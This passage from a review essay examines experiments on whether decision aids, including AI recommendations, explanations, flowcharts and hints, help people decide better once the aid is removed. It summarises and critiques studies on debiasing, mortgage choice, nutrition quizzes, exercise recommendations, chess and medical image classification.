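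The longest follow-up is of a whole course, described by Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*. The course taught rules against five biases, including letting sunk costs influence a choice and inferring causes from correlations alone. The improvement lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. Bishop and colleagues also note that debiasing does not always work, and that its effects can be modest and short-lived when it does. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* describes benefits that earlier researchers observed for up to three months.

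### Why the evidence on far transfer conflicts

Reviews of other kinds of training are much more pessimistic. Sala and Gobet (2017) found evidence against far transfer from chess, music and working-memory training, and in 2019 they concluded that cognitive training does not enhance general cognition. Callaway and colleagues cite both reviews to show that training mostly helps with tasks very similar to the exercises. They see the same problem in their own road-trip task, where the benefits were much smaller.

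Much of the disagreement is about what the training was supposed to improve. Chess lessons can make a child think better in general only if they strengthen some broad ability that other tasks share. A student who learns the sunk-cost rule needs only to recognise the next sunk cost and apply the rule. Both might count as far transfer, because the test looks nothing like the training, but the student's test problems require exactly what she was taught. The tutored players were in the student's position. People can therefore apply a rule across very different subjects without improving their general ability, so the positive results do not support the claims that Sala and Gobet reject.

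The distance between tasks is also hard to measure. An old theory by the psychologist Edward Thorndike holds that training transfers to the extent that two tasks share identical elements. According to a National Academies report, nobody could say in advance which elements matter. Some tasks that seem similar produce little transfer, and some that seem unrelated produce a good deal. The theory explains nothing if researchers decide what the tasks had in common only after seeing the result.

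A test can be distant from practice in several ways. The tests in the table below all called for the rule or strategy that people had learned, but they differ in the other respects.

| Test | What connected it with the training | Delay | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Same experiment, similar game | None or 1 day | Practice alone or with action feedback |
| Road trip | Same experiment, and a question about road trips | None | The same, or a video |
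| Opinion poll on cost-benefit choices | Nothing visible | 2 weeks | No training |
| Racing case | Nothing visible | 11 days to 43 days or more | Training not yet taken |

The older studies tested people after longer delays and with fewer reminders of the training than any test Callaway and colleagues ran, and trained people still did better. But they were compared with people who had no training at all. The tutored players faced a harder comparison, with people who had practised the same game for the same number of trials, some of whom had found the strategy by themselves.

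The teaching also differed. In the statistical training, teachers stated the rule and showed how it applied to ordinary choices, whereas players of the spider game had to infer a rule from penalties and highlighted locations. People who know a rule in words may find it easier to recognise in new settings, and may be less likely to apply it where it doesn't belong. This is a guess, because no experiment here compares the two kinds of teaching on the same far-transfer test. Lieder and colleagues found that practice with the tutor adds something to a verbal description, which suggests that the best training would include both.

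Callaway and colleagues propose largely avoiding the need for far transfer by training people on the decisions they actually have to make, or on very similar ones. For instance, a program that admissions officers use to assess applicants could give feedback when an officer looks at an applicant's gender before the qualifications. But if the program keeps giving feedback on every application, it becomes a working tool rather than a temporary tutor, and researchers would have to switch it off to see what the officers had learned.

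## Strategy instructions shown during the decision

A decision aid can describe a good strategy and leave the person to carry it out. The computer stores the strategy it finds as a value for every click in every possible state of knowledge. People can't follow a table with millions of entries, so the designer has to turn it into a diagram or a few sentences.

### Turning a computed strategy into a flowchart

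Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, developed a program for this called AI-Interpret. They used the spider game with a monkey in place of the spider. For each version of the game, they recorded 64 demonstrations of a computer using the best strategy on sample problems. They also built a vocabulary of about 14,000 true-or-false statements about a click, for example that the location is at the last step, or that the previous location showed the highest possible amount.

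AI-Interpret groups demonstrated clicks that have similar descriptions, then searches for a short rule that fits them and earns nearly as much as the original strategy. If it finds none, it discards the group that the vocabulary describes worst and tries again. This loses some of the strategy's subtler moves but produces a rule that people can use. The researchers turned the rule into a flowchart by hand. A player thinks of a location, answers questions about it, and arrives at either "Click it" or "Don't click it".

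The table gives the average score per trial for the computed strategies and for the flowchart rules when followed perfectly, then the median scores of people with and without a flowchart.

| Where the large amounts are | Best strategy | Flowchart rule, followed perfectly | People with flowchart | People without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 36.80 | 33.25 |
| First step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.45 | 22.85 |
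| Nowhere, all steps alike | 9.33 | 7.03 | 6.20 | 4.00 |

The flowchart significantly improved scores in the first and last rows. Where the large amounts came first, people's habit of starting nearby already worked well, and the difference in scores could have been due to chance.

These experiments show that people can follow a flowchart, and the researchers tried to prevent learning. The practice flowchart contained no useful strategy, so that nobody would learn one before the test. The researchers also paid people with a flowchart for matching its rule, and people without one for their score.

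In a fourth experiment with 440 people, Skirzyński and colleagues compared flowcharts with feedback on whether the player's first move was right. The median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback, and Skirzyński and colleagues concluded that flowcharts improve decisions more than this kind of training does. But both groups kept their help through all ten test trials, so the experiment compared the two kinds of support only while people had them. Action feedback is also a weak comparison, since it did not clearly beat practice alone in Callaway and colleagues' experiments.

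### From a flowchart to instructions

Using a flowchart is slow because the player has to think of each step herself and then check whether it is allowed. Becker and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that turns the rule behind the flowchart into a sequence of steps. It uses the demonstrations to find the order in which the parts of the rule applied, and what had changed when the next part began to apply. It joins the parts with words such as "until" and "next", then removes anything the description doesn't need.

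For the web with the large amounts last, the result is a plain version of backward planning. A dictionary then replaces the game's terms with those of another problem. In the mortgage version, the borrower looks up unseen long-term rates one at a time until she has seen them all or found the lowest rate possible. In the road-trip version, the traveller does the same with the prices of the most distant hotels.

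The researchers used the game's strategy for mortgages rather than computing a separate one. They assumed that the two problems have the same structure, which was true of the mortgages they designed. They chose the wording by testing several versions in pilot studies and keeping the one that people followed most. That is a sensible way to improve aided performance, but people may not learn most from the wording they follow most readily.

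Their experiment 1 compared instructions with flowcharts for the hardest of the three strategies. The 42 participants saw a web of coloured locations and clicked as directed. With instructions, 85.2% of their clicks matched the strategy and a trial took 21 seconds, compared with 68.8% and 32 seconds with a flowchart. The instructions were easier to follow, but the experiment did not test whether they improve decisions, because participants did not choose a route or earn any reward from one.

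### Choosing mortgages and planning road trips

In Experiment 2, Becker and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people to a control group and 55 to a group that received the strategy instructions. Everyone chose a mortgage eight times and planned a road trip eight times, with the two tasks in random order. The aided group read the instructions beforehand and was asked to try to understand them. The instructions then stayed at the top of the screen in red as advice for earning a high bonus, and people could ignore them.

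The researchers measured both how far-sighted people's searches were and how good their choices were. With three mortgages there are three long-term rates, so they calculated the share of a person's first three look-ups that went to long-term rates. Someone who opened two long-term rates and one first-year rate would score 67%. The road-trip score was a budget of $500 minus the cost of the hotels and a $10 fee for each look-up.

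| Average result | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people chose the cheapest mortgage | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Far-sighted search, mortgages | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Road-trip score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Far-sighted search, road trips | 35.1% | 63.8% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The effect was larger for mortgages, where a randomly chosen aided person would do better than a randomly chosen unaided one about 78 times in 100, compared with 66 times in 100 on the road trip.

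In about a third of the trials where people departed from the recommended strategy, they began with an immediate outcome. In another third, they began at the end, as advised, but then departed from the strategy, usually on their second look-up. People seem to grasp where to start more easily than how to continue, as Heindrich and colleagues also found with their tutor for flight planning.

The aided group had the advice on the screen for all 16 decisions, so their score of 80.7% doesn't show how much of the strategy, if any, they learned.

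Changes over the eight trials don't show whether people in the aided group were learning or just following the advice more closely. On the road trips, far-sighted search rose by about 3 percentage points per trial, with no significant difference between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that the aid did not limit learning. The rise in the control group probably does reflect learning, because those people had no advice to follow. In the aided group, it could equally mean that people were following the advice more closely. Similarly, in experiment 1, people's clicks matched the instructions increasingly well over ten trials, although there was no decision to learn about.

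### Why tutors don't settle the question

Becker and colleagues had reason to think that practice with their aid might build competence, because other experiments had shown that people can learn good strategies through practice and apply them to new problems. They cited Callaway and colleagues' tutor and the studies of unaided practice by He, Lieder and others.

But in both kinds of study, people had to decide for themselves where to look, and any feedback was about a choice they had just made. By contrast, a borrower with instructions on the screen can choose the right mortgage eight times in a row without having to work out which rate matters most.

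People may be able to learn without attempting the decisions themselves, though. In experiments by Consul and colleagues, people who only watched demonstrations of a strategy then planned better without help than people who had practised alone. This is better evidence for decision aids than the results from feedback tutors, but the viewers had nothing to do during a demonstration except take it in, whereas someone choosing a mortgage with an aid that will be available next time has little reason to remember its advice.

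One clear advantage of instructions over a tutor is that they state the whole rule, including the parts that tutored learners often missed. An aid may therefore teach more than a tutor, although it may also teach nothing.

The same group had tried teaching with such descriptions in *Encouraging far-sightedness with automatically generated descriptions of optimal planning strategies* (2021). The benefit transferred to a similar task in a different domain, but the effects on more naturalistic financial decisions were not statistically significant. Partly because of this result, Becker and colleagues put the advice beside the financial decision itself.

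### Tips in a virtual kitchen

An aid can also give just one piece of a strategy and let people work out the rest. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested this with a game in which the player manages a kitchen that must chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12, but the server is the fastest at plating. Players discover these speeds by assigning the work.

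The researchers recorded how people played without advice and trained a program to play well. They then looked for the simple rule that would have helped the recorded players most:

value of a tip = total, over the recorded decisions, of how good the final result would be after following the tip at that point

This calculation gives priority to mistakes that waste a lot of time. For comparison, the researchers derived another tip from how often the well-trained program made each assignment, whether or not the assignment mattered. They took a third tip from experienced players, who voted for the advice they thought most useful.

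In one version, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full kitchen. In the last round, those shown the algorithm's tip, that the chef should never plate, needed an average of 22.99 steps, compared with 23.86 for those shown no tip. The best possible result was 20 steps.

The other version was harder. After two rounds the chef left, and 1,011 people played four more rounds with only the sous-chef and the server. The slow server now had to cook two of the burgers, although players had just learned never to let the server cook. The table shows the average number of steps. The best possible was 34.

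| Round without the chef | No tip | Algorithm: server should cook twice | Players' vote: server should cook once | Frequency: sous-chef should plate twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38.73 | 38.19 | 38.26 | 38.74 |
| Second | 38.21 | 37.77 | 37.85 | 38.38 |
| Third | 38.17 | 37.25 | 37.62 | 38.42 |
| Fourth | 37.82 | 37.14 | 37.62 | 38.37 |

The algorithm's tip saved a modest amount in the final round, about two-thirds of a step. Its clearest benefit was that 19% of people who saw it played a perfect final round, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. The frequency-based tip was correct, but it concerned the end of the game, when little time could still be saved, and people who saw it did worse than people with no tip.

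In Bastani and colleagues' study, the control group averaged 38.21 in its second round, almost level with the 38.19 that the algorithm's group averaged in its first. Bastani and colleagues write, however, that the control group needed four rounds to reach that level.

In every round, participants could see any tip that still applied. With the full kitchen, the tip stayed above the orders in all three rounds. In the harder version, everyone, including the control group, saw the advice about the chef in the first two rounds. After that, both the advice and the chef were gone, so nobody could have followed it. Each group's new tip stayed visible until the end.

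The researchers nevertheless argue that people learned more than the tip itself. Players who read that the server should cook twice also became more likely to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Both rules are part of the best strategy, but these players had not been shown them, and the other groups did not learn them to the same extent. Players' comments fit this account. Several wrote that they had distrusted the tip at first because the server cooks so slowly, then tried it and found that it worked. The share of people following the tip more than doubled over the four rounds.

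This is good evidence that people did not follow the tip blindly, but weaker evidence that they discovered separate strategies. Some of the rules they weren't shown may simply follow from obeying the tip. A server busy cooking two burgers has little time to chop, and Bastani and colleagues explain that the tip frees the sous-chef to plate later on. The averages don't suggest faster learning after the first round either, since the group shown the algorithm's tip improved by 1.05 steps over the four rounds and the control group by 0.91.

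People who did learn could still misapply the lesson. After playing with the full kitchen, people imagined the kitchen without its chef and chose the advice they thought was best for that situation. Most often they chose the advice that the server shouldn't cook, which is wrong without a chef. This happened both among people who had played with tips and among those who hadn't.

### Experiments that take the explanation away

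No experiment published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have shown people a strategy description while they made decisions and then removed it. In the closest study, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), people received an explanation of a strategy during a learning phase and were then tested without it. They had to choose the best first test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, and the strategy was to pick the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no test can give, while a test that separates one from seven gives only 0.54 bits.

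The 144 participants completed three learning tasks with feedback on their answers. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations written by AI models, and a third saw short ones written by experts. All participants then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, three topics where the same strategy helps. The groups did not differ significantly on any topic (p = .32, .85 and .41).

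Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given none. This analysis was exploratory and averaged fewer than 20 people per group, so the result needs confirmation. The AI-written explanations gave no such advantage, although AI judges had rated explanations of that kind above shorter templates. Ai and colleagues suspect that the AI-written explanations were too long for the task. Becker and colleagues' two-sentence instructions are closer to the experts' style.

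Before the test questions, everyone saw a worked example that showed why two evenly balanced tests were the best ones. So even the group without explanations got a short lesson in the strategy, which may have hidden some of the benefit of the explanations the others received.

People did learn a machine's strategy in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025). Players made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the +400 links. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups found it independently.

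Each group had five generations of eight players. In half of the 30 groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had discovered the strategy. Players in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, usually the highest scorer. They watched that player's solutions to four networks, copied the moves and then solved the same networks themselves. After that they solved new networks alone. People in the second generation, who could learn directly from machines, scored about 405 points more on these new networks than people in the all-human groups, who had practised the same way with human examples. People were still using the strategy in the last generation in 9 of the 15 groups that had started with machines, but it had died out in the other six.

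About 30% to 50% of the players in the groups that began with machines described the strategy when asked how they had approached the task, so some had evidently understood it. However, the test came straight after practice. The players also had no written rule to follow and instead copied a machine's solutions move by move, which is closer to using an aid that recommends an answer.

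## Aids that recommend an answer, tested after removal

Most decision aids recommend an option, and people can act on a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, one player of a disc-based board game asked the assistant where to move, then sent "now?" four times. Other aids add an explanation, leave out the answer, or only warn that a decision is important. Experiments that remove the aid can show which of these help people decide better on their own.

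### An explanation with and without the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) gave people a 24-question quiz about which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. The first question on each fact measured what people already knew, the second might come with help, and the third measured what they had learned. The quiz mixed the facts together, and the median participant finished the study in six minutes.

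Every participant completed three conditions, with different facts in each. In one, people answered the second question alone and then found out whether they were right. In another, they also saw a one-sentence explanation. In the third, they had help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant and received no feedback on their answer. The instructions warned that the assistant was not always right, but it never made a mistake.

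The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised change = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct has a normalised change of 0.5, because she has closed half the gap to a perfect score. If the score falls, the formula divides the drop by the first score instead. The table gives the average changes in the three experiments, which differed in what the assistant showed.

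| What the assistant showed | People | Change while aided | Learning with the assistant | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| 2. The same, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| 3. Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

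All three versions of the assistant improved people's choices while they had it. But in experiment 1, people learned no more with it than from finding out whether they were right, even though they had the necessary fact in front of them. They learned a good deal from the sentence stating that fact when it came after their answer, but almost nothing extra when it came with a recommendation.

In experiment 2, some people had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, as in one of Trattner's proposed interfaces. They often corrected their answers after seeing it, but they learned no more than people who received right-or-wrong feedback. This is surprising, because people who received feedback with an explanation read the same sentence at the same point and learned almost three times as much. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may take feedback from human experts more seriously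 than advice from an AI, or pay more attention to a judgement on their answer than to optional extra information. People may also have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without using the explanation.

In experiment 3, the assistant gave the fact and left people to work out the answer. For example, it told them that avocados are a significant source of fat, and they had to notice which meal contained avocado. This small step seems to have been enough for people to learn. They learned significantly more than from right-or-wrong feedback (an effect size *r* of 0.23, between small and medium) and about as much as from feedback with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina got the idea from research on navigation. In one study, people who could see their position on a map found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but those without arrows learned more about the area.

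No experiment compared the explanation alone with the explanation plus a recommendation, so the contrast depends on comparing people across experiments. Most participants in the first two experiments were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid. That probably doesn't explain the result, because Gajos and Mamykina repeated experiment 3 with volunteers only and reached the same conclusions. A difference in layout is harder to rule out. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in experiment 3 and to the recommended answer in the other two, so people in experiment 3 may have learned more partly because they looked at the explanation for longer.

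People also had help with only one question per fact, which is far less practice than they would get with an aid they used every day. They learned facts, which are easier to explain in a sentence than a strategy for gathering information.

### Explaining why the obvious choice is wrong

People may learn from an aid that recommends an answer if its explanation deals with their own mistake. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that most aids justify a recommendation on its own (a "unilateral" explanation), whereas people want to know why it is better than the option they had in mind (a "contrastive" explanation).

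Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, who is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and its suitability for people who like groups. A contrastive explanation first shows that many people would choose resistance training, then covers only the differences between the two exercises.

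To predict the likely human choice, the researchers collected exercise choices that laypeople had made without help. They then fitted a scoring rule to them:

score of an exercise = sum of (weight of each criterion × how well the exercise meets it)

The criteria were intensity, goals and preferences. The researchers fitted the same rule to an exercise expert's choices to get a second set of weights. The AI usually recommended the exercise that scored highest under the expert's weights. The likely human choice was the exercise that scored highest under the laypeople's weights, excluding the recommended one.

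In an invented example, pilates rates 1 for muscle and 2 for flexibility, and resistance training rates 2 and 0. If laypeople give muscle a weight of 3 and flexibility a weight of 1, resistance training scores higher, 6 to 5. If the expert gives both a weight of 2, pilates scores higher, 6 to 4. Under the expert's weights, pilates is 4 points ahead on flexibility and 2 behind on muscle, and the explanation needs to cover both differences. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 put them into sentences, acknowledging that resistance training may build more muscle before explaining why pilates is better for flexibility.

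The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Everyone did five tasks without help, then 14 tasks with or without an aid, then five more without help. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table gives the average scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help on the 14 middle tasks | Unaided score afterwards | Advantage over no AI, in standard deviations |
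|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 0.30 |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 0.65 |

The explanations that used the predicted choice did significantly better than both one-sided explanations (p = .02) and no AI. All three contrastive versions significantly beat no AI, but the one-sided explanations did not after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. On five tasks, the 8-point lead over one-sided explanations is less than half a task per person.

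It's less clear that predicting people's choices mattered. The predicted choice's lead over a randomly chosen exercise could be due to chance (p = .09), and people may learn from comparing any two reasonable options. The model also predicted an average person's choice, although laypeople's choices varied widely. Buçinca and colleagues expect people to learn more from a model fitted to each user.

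The comparison with no AI needs some caution because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% with an AI's help, but describe no such rule for the group without AI. That group was also the smallest, with 87 people implied by the reported statistics, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the others. These differences could have made the aids look somewhat better than they were, but they matter less for the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

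Contrastive explanations did not make people better at spotting the AI's mistakes, since people followed 58% of its wrong recommendations with either kind of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, the exercise shown for comparison was wrong too, so the contrastive explanation didn't draw attention to a better option.

People's feelings were again a poor guide to their learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork found for other kinds of practice. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Those who chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs felt less competent than those who saw the predicted choice, but did not learn significantly less.

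### Predictions without reasons

*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) studied an aid that gave no reasons. In this experiment from Frankfurt, 291 people played an investment game. In each of 60 rounds they chose between a safe investment and a risky one that paid off only if the market was high. Four experts gave their opinions on whether the market was high or low.

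People had to work out which of the four experts to believe, because each expert's accuracy depended on the economy. When the economy was good, one expert was right 80% of the time and another 50%, and when it was bad they swapped. The other two swapped between 65% and 38%. An expert who is right 38% of the time is still useful to someone who knows to do the opposite. The program redrew the state of the economy at random every five rounds. People saw the true state of the market after every decision, so they could work out the pattern, and they had read in the instructions that doing so would earn them more.

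About half of the participants also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions stopped without warning after 30 decisions. The table shows how often each group made the better investment.

| | First 30 decisions | Last 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions in the first half | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| No predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The aided group's score fell by almost 10 points when the predictions stopped, but this doesn't mean they had lost skill. The other group, which had no predictions, got 55.6% right in its first five decisions. The aided group would probably have started at about the same level without predictions, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. In the first five decisions after the predictions stopped, the aided group got 61.3% right, compared with 66.1% for the other group. The aided group had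 apparently learned something from 30 aided decisions, but only about half as much as the other group did from 30 decisions with feedback alone.

The aided group also improved during the first half, from 68.7% in the first five decisions to 73.9% in the last five. They improved by following the prediction more often, not by learning, and they became less likely to overrule it when it was wrong. Becker and colleagues' aided participants may have improved over their trials for the same reason.

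The 3-point difference in the second half is less certain than its p-value (below .01) suggests. The test treated every decision as independent, although each person made 30 and people who are good at the game tend to be good throughout. When the researchers compared the groups in sets of five decisions, the difference was about 5 or 6 points in the first two sets, then smaller and not significant. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the aided group caught up, but that group's score did not rise significantly over the last 30 decisions.

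The researchers also tested whether blind trust made matters worse. Because the model's mistakes came at random, 12% of the aided group, about 18 people, saw a wrong prediction on their first decision. The model was equally accurate for everyone after that, but these people overruled it 25.9% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the rest of the group. They scored slightly lower than the rest while they had the predictions, though not significantly so. Once the predictions were removed, they scored higher (65.4% against 61.4%), level with the people who had never had predictions.

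This result fits Verification Learning Theory, but it comes from 18 people, and the difference is not significant at the usual level (p just under .08). This evidence is too weak to support the researchers' claim that the degree of blind trust "determines the ultimate performance drop".

### Naming the move or flagging the moment

An aid can also mark a decision as important without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in chess, in a 2025 working paper that Poulidis lists as *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, 36 of them with master titles. They played some games with an AI that showed them the best move at certain critical moments, some with an AI that only marked those moments as important, and the rest without help.

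Players who saw the best move improved most at that moment. In the following moves, which they played unaided, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who learned only that the moment was critical improved less at first but also played better in the following moves. Both kinds of help were better overall than none.

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the mistakes to lower effort and a break in the player's train of thought. Another possible explanation is that the recommended moves took players into positions they didn't know how to handle, however hard they tried. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), also a chess study, notes that recommending the best move assumes the player will follow it with the best play, but many players can't. When an AI could help only a limited number of times, moves that took account of how people actually play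 led to better results, especially for weak and average players.

A designer would have the aid give less advice if effort is the problem, or recommend moves that the player can follow up if the position is the problem. A test could have two groups continue from the same position, after the aid has given only one of them the move that led to it. That group should play worse if effort is the problem.

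The warnings helped expert players more than novices. For experts, a warning brought more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, while novices often needed more explicit help. Gajos and Mamykina similarly found that people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255). In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, after explanations that used the predicted choice, people who readily consider other points of view scored 52% on the later tasks, compared with 42% for others. Aids that leave more of the thinking to their users may therefore widen the differences between users.

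### Taking over a machine's mistakes

People can learn a bad rule as well as a good one. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), 86 medical students diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. In one version, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and in the other, if most were light. The students practised on 12 samples and had to get nearly all of them right to continue.

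Half of the students then classified 60 samples with a label from a simulated AI on each, and half classified them alone. The AI was right about every sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled wrongly. In the first version, it called them positive. No students received feedback. Afterwards, both groups classified 25 new samples without the AI. Five of these were half dark and half light, so the rule gave no answer.

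| | AI group, with the AI | Control group, same samples | AI group, afterwards | Control group, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on samples with 40% dark cells | 35% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other samples with a clear answer | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Evenly split samples given the label the AI had wrongly used | – | – | 76% | 39% |

About three-quarters of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed. The students made these errors on a task that the control group did almost perfectly, and after showing that they knew the correct rule.

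The AI group's answers on evenly split samples suggest that they had learned more than individual answers, because the AI had never labelled an evenly split sample. In the first version, the AI called samples with 30% dark cells negative and samples with 40% positive. Someone who paid attention to this would conclude that a sample becomes positive somewhere between the two. By that rule, a sample with 50% is clearly positive, and most of the AI group classified it that way. Vicente and colleagues describe the students as having acquired a new criterion for classifying samples.

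Some students may have had a reason for changing their minds, because the introduction described the AI as a system that helps doctors detect the disease early. They could have thought it took account of something the colour rule left out. Students who made more errors on the 40% samples also tended to rate the AI as more helpful (the correlation was .74 while they had the AI and .63 afterwards).

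Vicente and colleagues also report a small lasting benefit on the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, but there isn't much evidence for it. The control group got two per cent of its decisions on these samples wrong. That is about 13 errors among 43 students, and one or two careless people could have made most of them.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn nothing from a bare recommendation. Repetition may partly explain it. The students saw the same wrong label on ten similar samples, whereas Gajos and Mamykina's participants had help with only one question about each fact. The pattern was also easy to see in a single picture, while people in the investment game had to work out which experts to trust in an economy they couldn't observe. And the students got no feedback, so the AI's labels were their only sign of whether their own judgement was right.

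### Which aids taught people, and how soon the tests came

People learned most when the aid left them something to work out or addressed a mistake they were likely to make. A bare recommendation taught people a rule only when the rule was easy to see and the same kind of case came up repeatedly, and the rule they learned was wrong. Greater trust in the aid was associated with less learning in the investment game and more learned errors in the tissue task. These comparisons come from different tasks and people, so they don't show which feature matters most.

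The conclusion also depends on what people would have done without the aid. Buçinca and colleagues' group without AI scored 32% at the end, close to the 30% that unaided people had averaged in earlier trials, so almost any useful information might have done better. Gajos and Mamykina set a harder standard by comparing their aids with practice that included feedback, as did Bauer and colleagues. The explanation without a recommendation matched that practice, and the opaque predictions fell short of it. None of these experiments found an aid that taught people more than practice with good feedback.

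| Study | Aided practice | Test without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | One question per fact | Later in the same six-minute study |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 14 tasks | The next five tasks |
| Bauer and colleagues | 30 decisions | The next 30 decisions |
| Poulidis and colleagues | Certain moves in a game | The following moves of the same game |
| Vicente and colleagues | 60 samples | The next 25 samples |

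None of the studies tested people a day or more after the aid was removed. The chess study had the shortest gap, and its results may reflect players' concentration during a game more than their skill. The errors students picked up from the aid might fade once they received feedback on their own diagnoses, and the advantage from contrastive explanations might disappear within a week.

Most of these aids also taught something other than a decision strategy in Becker and colleagues' sense. The quiz taught facts about food, and the exercise task taught facts about exercise and how to weigh them. Becker and colleagues' mortgage instructions are similar to the explanation that taught people, in that both leave people to find the answer themselves. But the explanation let people work out how to use a fact, while the instructions leave little of the strategy to work out. The explanation's success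 is therefore only weak evidence that the instructions would teach a borrower anything.

In all five experiments, the help appeared whether or not people wanted it. Outside the laboratory, people often decide when to ask an AI. Experiments that vary when help is available or what it costs can show whether that choice affects what people learn.

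## Help on request and the work people still do themselves

Letting people choose when to ask for help makes the evidence harder to interpret. People who ask often may find the task difficult or dull and might have learned little even without help, so comparing them with people who ask less can make help look harmful when it isn't. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning access to help or its price, but they then measure only the average effect of access, because people still choose how to use the help.

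Many of these researchers claim that an aid harms learning when it replaces a person's own reasoning. The randomised comparisons and the comparisons between types of user differ in how strongly they support this claim.

### Paying for a hint

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. They had two attempts at each puzzle. After the first, they learned how many objects were in the right place, and at the end they saw the solution. Some objects also had marks linked to particular positions, a pattern people could learn and use.

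Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again for about eight minutes. In two of the conditions, people could ask a simulated AI for the position of a randomly chosen object. The AI was always right, but people weren't told this. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one condition and 0.18 in the other. If every request revealed a new object, five requests would reveal the whole order, leaving 0.5 points with the smaller deduction and 0.1 with the larger.

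The researchers combined accuracy and speed in one score:

score = objects in the right place ÷ minutes taken

Someone who places five objects correctly scores 4 if they take 75 seconds and 3 if they take 100 seconds, so their score can fall without any extra mistakes.

| Condition | People | Requests per person | Gain in score from first to last phase | Seconds per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
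| No AI | 42 | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| High price | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Low price | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

People gained less when help was cheaper, as the claim predicts, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the low-price group and the group with no AI was only just significant on a one-tailed test with a lenient limit of .10 (t = 1.30), and an ordinary two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .20. Accuracy in the last phase was almost the same in all three groups (p = .91). The clearest difference was that people who had had cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had never had any (p = .01). The high-price group was not slower, so a small charge may be enough to prevent the harm, if the harm is real.

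The researchers also measured how much people worked independently. Their "solo share" is the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person spends before first asking for help, and it counts the whole time if she never asks. They fitted a model in which each person has an underlying ability that shows in both accuracy and speed:

change in ability = constant + a × starting ability + b × solo share

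The estimate of b was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. By this estimate, someone who worked alone for one more minute of the 20 would later be about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. The number of requests had no detectable relationship with the change in ability. The researchers conclude that learning depends more on how much people think for themselves than on how often they ask for help.

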